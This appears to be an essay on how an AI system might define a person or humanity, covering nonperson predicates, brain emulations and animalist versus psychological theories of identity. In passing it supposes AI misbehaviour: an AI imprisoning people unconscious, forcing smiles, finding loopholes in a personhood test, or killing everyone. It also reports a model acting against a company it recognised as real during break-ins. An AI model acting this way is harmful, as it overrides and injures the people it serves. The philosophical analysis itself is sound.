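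This is good evidence that models can learn ordinary categories, but questions about everyday objects do not show what a model would count as human in an unfamiliar case. There may also be no agreed answer to learn, because people disagree about whether an emulation would be a human being. A model that learned their usage perfectly would learn that disagreement too.

A model may also have the right concept but pursue a goal that misuses it. Yudkowsky points out that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might force people's faces into permanent smiles. An AI that could identify humans without error and had the goal of maximising their number might keep billions of people unconscious in storage. In Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins, Opus 4.7's output usually identified its target as a real company, but the model often still acted against it. Labelling every human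 correctly in a test is much weaker evidence of how a system will act than of its ability to recognise people.

### A test that must never dismiss a person

An AI that predicts people's wishes needs models of people. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that a simulation of someone could be so detailed that it was itself a person, and that ending the calculation might then kill that person. He hoped that an AI could manage with less detail, because a whole population may be easier to predict than an individual. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with something, without knowing what any particular person would say.

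In *Nonperson Predicates*, an essay from December 2008, he proposed a one-sided test for such models. The test may fail to recognise any number of nonpersons, but it must never classify a person as a nonperson. A later wiki entry, *Nonperson predicate*, gives the two possible verdicts as "Definitely not a person" and "Don't know".

Elkan's threshold rule can express the same demand. If nothing could ever outweigh the harm of treating a person as a non-person, the threshold falls to zero, so the AI should treat a model as a person if there is any chance that it is one.

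A full definition of a person would have to include every person and exclude everything else. It would have to classify a chimpanzee, a newborn baby and a simulated brain, which might require a theory of consciousness that nobody has. A nonperson predicate can answer "Don't know" for all three, because it only has to identify some things that are certainly not people. For instance, an AI could predict when a woman will catch her bus from a table of her past journeys, which the predicate could classify as not a person. The predicate would answer "Don't know" for a simulation of her whole brain, so the AI could not use one.

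The test also has to clear enough models to be useful. *Nonperson predicate* notes that a rule that cleared only rocks would never wrongly clear a person, but nobody could build a capable AI that obeyed it. The entry also warns that an AI with reasons to model humans accurately might tend to find loopholes in any test. Even tiny error rates could matter, because an AI might consider so many models. If it considered 10 billion, one in every 1,000 was a person, and the test wrongly cleared one person in a million, ten people would be wrongly cleared.

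*On What Selves Are*, an essay on whose volition an AI should extrapolate, suggests that a machine of human intelligence could identify people by giving them a Turing test. It treats personhood as a cluster concept, meaning that something qualifies if it has enough of the typical features, none of which is essential. Contrary to the essay's claim, the Turing test would not supply the indicator that Yudkowsky wanted. Passing might be a reason to treat something as a person, but failing doesn't show that it isn't one, since a baby would fail and interrogators often mistake adults for machines.

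A one-sided test suits decisions about whom to protect, but not decisions about whose wishes to count. If an AI gave a vote to every program it could not rule out as a person, anyone with enough computers could gain influence by running more of these programs. Designers might therefore need a generous rule for deciding whom to protect and a stricter one for deciding whose wishes set the goal.

### When only emulations remain

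An AI's goal could also be to keep humanity alive, regardless of what people want. Critch and Krueger (2020) chose to study human extinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, partly because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees that it matters. Extinction is concrete when a disaster kills everybody and leaves nothing behind, but Critch and Krueger also ask whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations remained.

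Suppose everyone on Earth agrees to a brain scan, the scans produce 8 billion working emulations, and the last biological human dies soon afterwards. An AI that counted human organisms would find none, while one that counted human minds might find 8 billion. Each count would be correct under its own definition of a human, and more information about the emulations' behaviour would not reconcile them.

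Sauchelli connects disagreements like this one with two theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which an organism normally supports. Which theory is right makes no difference in everyday life, because the organism and the mind are in the same place and usually end together. But if machines keep a woman's body alive after she has permanently lost all memory and experience, she still exists according to animalism but not according to the psychological approach.

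People usually argue for the psychological approach by imagining a brain transplant. If surgeons moved a man's brain into another body, and his memories and character went with it, many people would say that he now had a different body. This suggests that they identify him with his mind. Animalism fits the way biologists describe humans, but Sauchelli denies that it is the only scientifically respectable view, because someone can believe that we are minds without believing in souls.

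Some animalists think a human organism continues to exist after it dies, so a corpse could be one of us. By that standard, humanity would survive even if everyone were dead, as long as their corpses were preserved. An AI that used animalism to measure human survival would therefore have to count only living organisms.

The psychological approach doesn't automatically favour emulations, because its supporters disagree about which mental states matter, how much of them must continue over time, and whether they must stay in the same brain. If a mind needs organic tissue, an emulation is only an imitation of the person who died. The approach also means that an event that erased everyone's memories would be the end of all of us if we exist only as long as our memories continue, even though the number of living bodies would not change.

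### Descendants and artificial successors

Writers on existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential, often use "humanity" for more than one species. Sauchelli quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who includes any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to. Sauchelli also quotes Hilary Greaves, who thinks our successors evolving into a different species would not in itself be a cause for concern.

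A definition in this spirit has to include our descendants but exclude the AI systems these writers fear. Ord's wording shows how hard that is, because an AI with moral judgement might well be a new kind of moral agent that we had given rise to.

Sauchelli tries out a property he calls H. Something has H if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is another biological organism with the right relation to our species. That relation could include ancestry and the ability to appreciate and develop human culture. A future species that descended from us, spoke some of our languages and improved our technology would have H, but a computer program would not.

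The right relation, H, would be a matter of degree. If each generation kept 99.9% of the relevant traits of the one before, people 1,000 generations from now (roughly 25,000 years) would have about 37% of ours (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). No single generation would mark the end of humanity, so a definition that used H would need to set an arbitrary minimum degree of it.

H also fits badly with both theories. Sauchelli imagines an environmental disaster that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with artificial material. An animalist who had widened the theory to include H would still have to call this extinction, even if the survivors later returned to biological bodies, because so little of each organism would continue. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and advises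 them to adopt a psychological theory. But on most psychological theories, H is a property we could lose without ceasing to exist.

The table shows whether humanity would survive on each view if the beings in the left-hand column were the only ones left.

| Who remains | Animalism, *Homo sapiens* only | Animalism with H | Minds that need organic brains | Minds that could run on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
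| A new species with minds like ours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human brains in artificial bodies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emulations | No | No | No | Yes, if copying preserves what matters |
| Digital AI with conscious minds like ours | No | No | No | Possibly |

On either form of animalism, a non-biological AI could never be one of us, however intelligent it was. If our minds need biological tissue, an AI would need the right kind of tissue as well as the right kind of consciousness, and most people who worry about AI don't have such a system in mind. A digital AI might qualify only if functionalism is true, the theory that a mental state depends on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of. Even then, intelligence would not be enough, and the AI would need whatever makes us what we are, such as consciousness and some continuity in its memories, plans and character.

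Sauchelli thinks that if a pandemic killed every member of *Homo sapiens* but AI systems of this kind survived, a functionalist could consider this a better outcome for humanity than having no successors at all. He doubts that any present AI system could be one of us, because he is not convinced that our kind of consciousness can exist in digital form. He adds that an AI might deserve moral recognition anyway, as some animals do.

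A functionalist can still object to being replaced by AI. On the functionalist view, a new AI with a humanlike mind would be one of us in the way that a newborn baby is, but it would no more continue the lives of existing people than a baby continues the lives of strangers. If the AI killed all 8 billion people now alive, their lives would be lost even if humanity survived in the wide sense that includes such AIs. Humans can be dangerous too, so no theory of what we are can be relied on to exclude dangerous AI.

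Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts instead from what people value. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that those who carry on and achieve things have human bodies. Sauchelli replies that she needs to explain why this bodily kinship should matter enough to guide policy. His demand is reasonable, but people who reject emulation for themselves should not have to supply a theory before an AI respects their refusal.

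Designers could forbid an AI to kill, scan or replace any existing person without that person's consent. This would protect existing people without settling whether a person is a mind or an animal. Someone who believed she was a mind could choose to become an emulation, and an animalist could decline. The rule would not cover people who do not exist yet, so if the AI's goal included future generations, its designers would still have to define who counts as human.
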